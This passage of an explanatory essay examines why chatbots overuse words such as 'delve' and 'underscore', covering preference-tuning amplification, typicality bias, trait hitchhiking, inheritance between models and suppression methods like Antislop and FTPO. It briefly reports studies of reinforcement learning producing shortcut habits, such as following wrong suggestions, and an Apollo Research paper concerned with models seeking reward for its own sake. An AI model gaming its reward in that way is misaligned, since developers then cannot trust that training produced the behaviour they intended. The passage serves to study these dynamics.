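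One assumption behind the formula is that training reaches the optimum. Developers usually stop earlier, so the habit is weaker than the formula implies. DPO can also overshoot the optimum. Preference data often contain only one judgement of each pair, and a model that memorises the pairs will treat each judgement as unanimous. A 52.4% preference then looks like a 100% preference within each pair, which only an infinite reward difference would fit. Conflicting judgements on other pairs limit this overshoot only to the extent that the model generalises from one pair to another.

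Another assumption is that the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the raters' true odds. A leaning of 2.4 points is easy to miss among the other differences between answers. If the reward model misses it, training won't amplify it. If the model puts the preference at 55% instead of 52.4%, the factor at *β* = 0.1 rises from 2.6 to 7.4. Training therefore amplifies errors in the score just as it amplifies preferences. The calculation also amplifies errors in the experiment's estimate. The 95% confidence interval around the 52.4% runs from about 49% to 55.5%, which at *β* = 0.1 gives a range from a fall of a third to a ninefold rise.

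The assumption that the two versions differ in only one word is the most clearly false. Juzek and Ward's participants compared whole abstracts, and the favoured ones contained several of the scored words. If four words shared the reward difference equally, each would get 0.024, which would multiply its odds by 1.3 instead of 2.6.

With the measured preference and a typical *β*, one round of tuning increases the use of a whole style two- or threefold, and any one word in it by less. The increases in Llama were much larger, so either the true preference for some words was much stronger than the experiment's average, or something else contributed.

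### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose one such addition. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives it, and write the reward as

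*r* = *r*_true + *α* ln(starting probability),

where *r*_true is how good the answer really is and *α* is the strength of the bias.

Putting this into the formula for the optimum has a striking effect. The starting probability now appears twice, once on its own and once inside the reward, and the two combine into a power:

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(*r*_true / *β*).

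Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same, so only the power matters. Suppose a model can finish a sentence in two equally good ways and starts by choosing the first 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1. Raised to the sixth power, they become 11.4 to 1, so the model now chooses the first way 92% of the time, even if no rater noticed either wording.

To estimate *α*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer that was more predictable to a base model got the higher helpfulness rating more often than not. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting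 the higher rating, which is a win rate of about 59%. At *β* = 0.1, these values of *α* give powers of 6.7 and 7.5.

Those powers are far too high for answers of ordinary length. The estimates come from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. In an answer of 100 tokens, a change in the total moves the average by only a hundredth as much, so an *α* of 0.57 becomes 0.0057 and the power drops from 6.7 to 1.06. The 60/40 choice then shifts only to 61/39. A power near six makes sense only for answers about one token long. The HelpSteer ratings still support typicality bias quite well, but the bias explains far less of the overuse of a single word in a long answer than those powers suggested.

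The wider evidence for the bias is also harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference collections and tested them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time. Most of these pairs had no separate correctness ratings, so raters may have chosen answers because they were better, and the better answers may also have been more predictable. GPT-4, not people, had judged one of the collections.

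A preference for typical text could favour "delve" even though the word is rare, because a rare word can still be likely in a particular sentence. Few verbs fit the gap in "this study ___ into the causes", and "delves" might well be the most likely one.

Typicality bias should make "delves" rarer in ordinary scientific prose. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to choose the verb before "into" appears. At that point "delves" competes with "investigates", "examines" and "explores", which were far more common in abstracts written by people. Suppose the starting model gives "investigates" a probability of 30% and "delves" 1%. Typicality bias in effect raises these probabilities to a power above one, which widens the gap, and a power of six would all but eliminate "delves".

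Raters' liking for typical text could help "delve" only if the word was already among the model's most likely choices. The register of chatbot prompts may make it likely in some contexts, such as the essays where the base version of Llama 3.1 wrote "delve into" so often, and example answers may make it likely in others. If the base model already tends to use the word in that register, raters who like typical text will favour it too. If the word is common only in the example answers, this explanation is weaker, because text typical of those answers isn't necessarily familiar to raters. One could check by giving an open base model a few thousand sentence openings and seeing where "delves" ranks among its predicted next words.

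Typicality bias better fits another complaint about chatbots, that they give the same answer again and again. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls when the options should have been equally likely. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models vary more than the text they are supposed to match. It also notes that the largest loss of variety comes during SFT in some model families and during DPO in others. A study by Liu, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found instead that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

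### Words that travel with good answers

Typicality isn't needed either if a word keeps turning up in answers that win for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *s* be 1 for an answer that contains "delve" and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *ω* be the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability. The change in the share of answers with "delve" is the covariance of the two:

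change in share = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

If 2% of answers contain the word and a step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average, for whatever reason, the covariance is 0.02 × 1.2 − 0.02, or 0.004, and the share rises to 2.4%. Soubki and colleagues stress that this calculation can't forecast the rise, because it requires knowing how the probabilities changed. It does confirm that reinforcement learning can't spread a word that appears in no answers, because the covariance is then zero. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, likewise describe reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours that a model learned in pretraining.

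Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score. A trait that was more common among the good answers became more frequent even though it didn't affect the reward, and a trait more common among the bad ones became less frequent.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from another person, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. When suggestions were right at most 25% of the time, the models ended up ignoring them. When suggestions were right half the time, one run in three produced a model that later followed almost every wrong suggestion. At both 75% and 90%, two runs in three did. The Price equation accounted for the measured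 change to within 0.016.

Following a suggestion that is usually right does earn reward, so this habit is closer to a shortcut than to overusing a word like "delve", which earns nothing by itself. The variation between runs may be more relevant. With the same recipe and reward, some runs produced a strong habit and others produced none, depending on the random seed and the particular sums. Two companies with similar raters could therefore end up with models that overuse different words partly by luck, and there may not be a reason for every word on the list.

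Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. The paper predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. Apollo's main concern is misaligned behaviour such as seeking reward for its own sake, and applying the prediction to vocabulary is a guess. But "underscore" and "crucial", unlike "radar", fit almost any subject, so they have many more chances to appear in a winning answer.

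### Habits that one model passes to another

A habit can outlast the round of training that produced it. When a developer fine-tunes a new model on answers that an older chatbot wrote, the new model learns to use words at roughly the older one's rates. The penalty in preference tuning keeps it close to that starting point. If the new model's raters have no view about "delve", the reward difference is 0, the multiplier is 1, and the habit stays as it was. The new model then overuses the word even though nobody who worked on it wrote or preferred it. Removing the habit would take raters who dislike the word about as strongly as earlier raters liked it.

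If the new raters share the old preference, the multipliers compound. At *β* = 0.1, a preference of 52.4% multiplies the odds by 2.6 in the first model and by 6.8 in total by the second, the same as one round at *β* = 0.05. After four rounds the factor is 47, and after five it is 122. A slight preference could produce an 84-fold rise without any single round being extreme. This assumes that fine-tuning copies the rate perfectly and that raters still like the word as it becomes common. The backlash against "delve" makes the second assumption doubtful after early 2024.

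The inherited answers needn't be numerous. According to *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), the 3,053 stories behind the Elias-and-lighthouse pattern were 3.8% of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data and less than one in a million of all the documents the model learned from. Yet they had an outsized influence on the stories it wrote. The name Elias is uncommon in literature and on the web, so the model wasn't copying the most common names. One possible explanation in the study is that preference tuning steered the model towards the stories that were safest for work. Whoever or whatever wrote those stories, a developer who added a few thousand answers from another chatbot could plausibly import the words it overuses in the same way.

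OpenAI's account of the goblins is the best-documented case of a developer feeding a model's own verbal habit back into later training. The evidence that this happened with "delve" is circumstantial. Post-training made Llama 3.2 use most of ChatGPT's marker words more often. Llama could have inherited those words from ChatGPT, but the overlap could also come from similar raters or from a similar idea at both companies of how an assistant should sound.

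Model graders can also pass on a preference without supplying any text, and they may do so more strongly than people. People disagree with one another, which keeps *p* close to a half, but a single grader applies the same leaning to every pair. In the Mandarin study by Peng and colleagues, one chatbot's score for "not X, but Y" was 0.63 where the context didn't call for it. That score isn't exactly a choice rate, but a choice rate of 0.63 would multiply the odds of the construction by about 200 at *β* = 0.1.

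Chatbots can inherit vocabulary from earlier chatbots, which makes it harder to link a chatbot's vocabulary to the people who trained it. A company could hire all its annotators in Manila and still release a model that writes like an earlier one whose annotators lived elsewhere. The first chatbots, including the ChatGPT of 2022, are the safest place to look for the influence of annotators' own English, because their developers had few other chatbots to copy.

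## How the favoured words change between model versions

Some of the favourite words of OpenAI's models changed completely within two years. Annotators' English changes slowly, and a chatbot trained on an older one's answers should inherit most of its habits. If either were the main influence on a chatbot's vocabulary, its favourite words would stay much the same from one version to the next.

### From "delves" to "underscore"

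Juzek and Ward compared ChatGPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They had GPT-4o-mini write abstracts from the same summaries they had given ChatGPT-3.5, then counted the same words. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 |
| delve | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| groundbreaking | 38.9 | 17.6 |
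| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| underscore | 18.1 | 1,365.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 |
| emphasizing | 138.2 | 367.6 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 |
| garnered | 20.8 | 173.2 |

"Delves" fell by 87%, while "underscore" became 75 times as common. Together, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" appeared about 2,700 times per million words, or roughly once every two abstracts. That is nearly 190 times the rate in PubMed abstracts from 2020.

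Writers use "delves" to introduce a topic ("this study delves into") and "underscore" to stress that a result matters ("these findings underscore"), so "underscore" didn't replace "delves" as a synonym. "Emphasizing" also became more common, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have stressed importance more in general. The rise of "underscore" therefore needs its own explanation, separate from whatever reduced "delves".

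Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, that raters may have reacted to the overuse, or that their own method may have produced the difference. Their main worry is that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the summaries for both models. But shared source text should make the two sets of abstracts more alike, so it's unlikely to have caused such a large difference. They had also told GPT-4o-mini that it was a world-leading scientist, which might have encouraged grander prose. When they had the larger GPT-4o write 500 abstracts as a scientist and 500 as a helpful assistant, they saw no noticeable difference from GPT-4o-mini. A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o-mini is a separate model with its own pretraining, so the comparison can't show that post-training caused the change.

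Newer models from other companies, as well as OpenAI's, have dropped "delve" and "intricate". Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found this in *Beyond Via*, where they had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts from 2022 and propose titles for them. Some of the newer models, including DeepSeek's models and GPT-5 nano, favoured "via" and "beyond" in titles, and in 2025 both words began to appear in real arXiv titles more often than their earlier trend predicted. Most of the models also overused "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano didn't. In real abstracts that word rose sharply and then fell back almost to its old trend, perhaps because researchers had moved to models like GPT-5 nano.

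Korean abstracts provide a small test of whether a model's favoured words depend on its developer or its age. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* used 1,437 abstracts generated by three OpenAI models, one Anthropic model and one model from a Korean developer. The Korean developer's model, released in late 2024, favoured the words that had peaked in published abstracts that year. This is consistent with models of the same age favouring the same words even when different companies make them, but the evidence includes only one model from the Korean developer.

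### Thousands of tells in late 2026

The broadest comparison of recent versions is *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), from the digital marketing agency Graphite. It compared 10,000 articles by people with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. The human articles all predate ChatGPT, and the models wrote theirs from summaries of them, according to Сизов (2026), in *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»*. Every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask it to sound human or avoid known habits. Druck defines a "tell" as a word, phrase or sentence pattern that is common enough to count reliably and that a model uses at least twice as often as people do.

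The nine models had nearly 13,000 tells between them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers and a group of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. But it used negating phrases, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as the human writers.

Claude and Gemini had other habits. Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people did but made "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often. Gemini used intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often as people did and favoured formal transitions such as "furthermore". About 65% of the tells appeared in only one company's models. This finding and the Korean result could both hold if a few conspicuous words rise and fall across the industry while most habits stay specific to one company.

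Tells also changed between versions from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than Sol, and only 45% of their combined list appeared in both, so each model shared roughly 60% of its tells with the other. The cut-off exaggerates the turnover, because a phrase that falls from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate drops off the list, but the cut-off can't explain differences of 14 or 17 times.

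The finding about Claude's em dashes was out of date within weeks. The October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used them 99% less often than Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives the rates as 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one in 67,000 words. Opus 5.5 still had 2,548 tells, only 4% fewer than Opus 5. It used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is genuinely" one twenty-sixth as often. One of its most extreme tells was "this matters", which it used at 116 times the human rate.

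Graphite concludes that tells change but don't go away. That is fair, although Claude's total fell by about a third over a longer period, from 3,746 in Opus 4. OpenAI's models show no such improvement. Astra's overall choice of words was further from the human articles than Sol's or the older GPT-4.1's.

The company has published its articles and lists of tells, so others can check the counts. But its results come from one prompt and one kind of web article, so some tells may reflect how a model handles that assignment rather than its general vocabulary. On "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement, Opus 5.5 scored 1.6 times as high as the human writers and Astra 1.2 times. These scores need more caution because Claude Opus 5 assigned them, and a different grader might have rated the flourishes differently.

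A separate test found that em dashes had also nearly disappeared from another Claude model's answers. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026) reports figures from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that put 900 English questions to different models without extra instructions. Fable 5.1 used an average of 6.4 em dashes per answer, while Fable 5.2 used about one for every 20 answers. The newer answers were 43% shorter, but that alone would have left about 3.6 em dashes per answer. The change didn't make Fable 5.2 sound more natural, as it had only an estimated 25% chance of beating Fable 5.1 in a comparison of naturalness. Anthropic hasn't explained which change in training removed the em dashes.

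### How to suppress a tic

The simplest remedy is to ask the chatbot to stop, but for years that was unreliable. On 14 November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions. "It finally does what it's supposed to do", he wrote. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* notes that the company confirmed the change on Threads. According to Digital Trends, a request in an ordinary message still might not work. The announcement did not address how often ChatGPT used em dashes when users had not asked it to avoid them.

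*Artificial Epanorthosis* measured how much a one-line instruction reduces emphatic self-correction, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Three sizes of Claude wrote 72 Italian texts, half of them with a request to write affirmatively and avoid such phrasing. With the request, the phrasing was 72% less frequent in speeches, 70% less frequent in argumentative essays and 48% less frequent in promotional copy, though the drop in promotional copy could easily be due to chance. The two larger models stopped using it, while the smallest used it about half as often as it did without the request.

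These reductions brought the speeches and essays close to the paper's human rates, about 14 and 12 uses per 10,000 words. But those human rates may be far too high. When annotators checked an early version of the Italian detector, they judged 82% of its hits in chatbot text to be genuine, but only 17% of those in human text. Most of the rest were ordinary uses of "but". A chatbot that matches the measured human rate may therefore still use the figure much more than people do.

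Blocking words during generation is more reliable but awkward to do well. If a model splits "catatonic" into the tokens "cat" and "atonic", a ban on the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, let the model finish an unwanted phrase before acting. Their program then returns to the start of the phrase, makes its first token less likely and has the model choose again. The new probability is

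*p*_new = *p*_old × 10^(−10*s*),

where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.2, the token becomes a hundredth as likely.

A weak ban still allows a word that the text needs. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 while the best alternative, "mural", has 0.0005. If the ban divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, the word is left at 0.0099, still about 20 times as likely as "mural". If the program also discards any option less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, "tapestry" remains the only choice.

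At full strength, this method removed every listed pattern from stories by Gemma 3 12B without lowering their quality scores. It slowed output by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, though Paech and colleagues consider lists that long excessive for most purposes. Ordinary token banning did much worse, lowering the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100 with 8,000 patterns.

Further training can remove a habit without slowing the model down. Paech and colleagues recorded each point where their program had blocked an unwanted continuation, along with acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the unwanted continuation was "Elara", and the alternatives included "Nadia" and "Freya". Gemma used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. They then trained the model to prefer the alternatives, using both DPO and their own method, FTPO.

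FTPO stops widening the gap between the model's internal scores for an alternative and for the unwanted token once that gap reaches a target, *m*. If the current gap is Δ, the weight on that comparison is (*m* − Δ)/*m*, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With *m* = 2, a tie gets full weight, a gap of 1 gets half and a gap of 2 gets none. A further penalty discourages changes to the scores of all other tokens. DPO has no such cut-off, so it can keep widening the gap and disturb the scores of the rest of the vocabulary.

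| Gemma 3 12B after training | Fall in banned patterns | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, FTPO achieved only 66% suppression, because the researchers had to restrict the training to stop the model from repeating itself. GPT-5 graded the writing, so human readers might have judged the damage differently. The suppression figures also cover only the listed patterns, so a model could meet the target and start overusing others, much as Opus 5.5 stopped using em dashes but kept thousands of other tells.

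DPO did even worse against emphatic self-correction. *Artificial Epanorthosis* reports that after DPO training on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers, the device became more common in new Italian texts, rising from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. The model had learned to rank the training pairs correctly without learning to write differently. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers worked far better, cutting the rate in Qwen2.5-7B by 98%, from 75.4 to 1.7.

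That fine-tuning produced a small add-on to the model, which a user can apply at partial strength. At three-quarters strength, the figure appeared in essays at about the measured human rate. But at one-quarter strength, its rate in promotional copy rose from 68.5 to 96.0, so the figure doesn't become steadily rarer as the strength increases. These are small pilot experiments, and the paper reports no formal check on whether the plainer texts kept their meaning.

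### What could make one tic replace another

A stable annotator dialect poorly explains why the favoured words change between versions. People who wrote "delve" in 2022 would still have written it in 2024, and no variety of English is known to use "underscore" anywhere near as often as GPT-4o-mini does. Annotators could still be the source of "delve" in the first ChatGPT, because later training can remove a pattern whatever its origin.

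A change of workforce could account for part of the decline. Remotasks cut off Nigerian workers in March 2024, four months before GPT-4o-mini appeared. If those workers had been keeping "delves" frequent in OpenAI's models, its use should have fallen at about that time, and it did. But the publicity about "delve" came within weeks of the closure, and OpenAI acknowledged the overuse on 8 April, so the timing is consistent with either a new workforce or a reaction to the complaints. A new workforce at OpenAI also wouldn't explain why other companies' models stopped using the word, unless those companies had changed annotators too or were training on OpenAI's newer output.

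Raters who had learned to distrust the word could also have reduced its use. If GPT-4o-mini had started with ChatGPT-3.5's habits, then by the tuning formula with *β* = 0.1, an eightfold fall would require raters to choose the version with "delves" about 45% of the time. A rate of 42%, as in Juzek and Ward's first experiment for abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, would be enough for a 25-fold fall. The 75-fold rise of "underscore" would require about as strong a preference as the rise of "nuanced" in Llama.

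Deliberate filtering could produce much the same pattern. Developers do filter words, as OpenAI did with "goblin", and Druck told Franzen that he suspects they test for well-known tells and try to remove them. Em dashes are the most likely case of this, since they fell to far below the human rate in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a very low rate doesn't prove intent. Freeburg found no em dashes in some Llama models, and Meta may never have tried to remove them. An outright ban on "delve" is less likely, because GPT-4o-mini used that form almost as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did, while "delves", "delved" and "delving" all became much rarer.

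Phrases that hardly anyone complains about are better evidence of how word use changes when developers don't deliberately correct it. Few readers associate "in addition" or "need not" with chatbots, so developers had little reason to filter them and raters had little reason to distrust them. Their frequency still changed more than tenfold between two OpenAI models. Differences in each version's example answers and rewards would explain this well, since the Italian experiment shows that fewer than 800 answers can nearly eliminate a habit. New annotators for each version could have a similar effect. To separate these causes, a developer would need to retrain one version twice, once with different rewards but the same annotators, and once the reverse.
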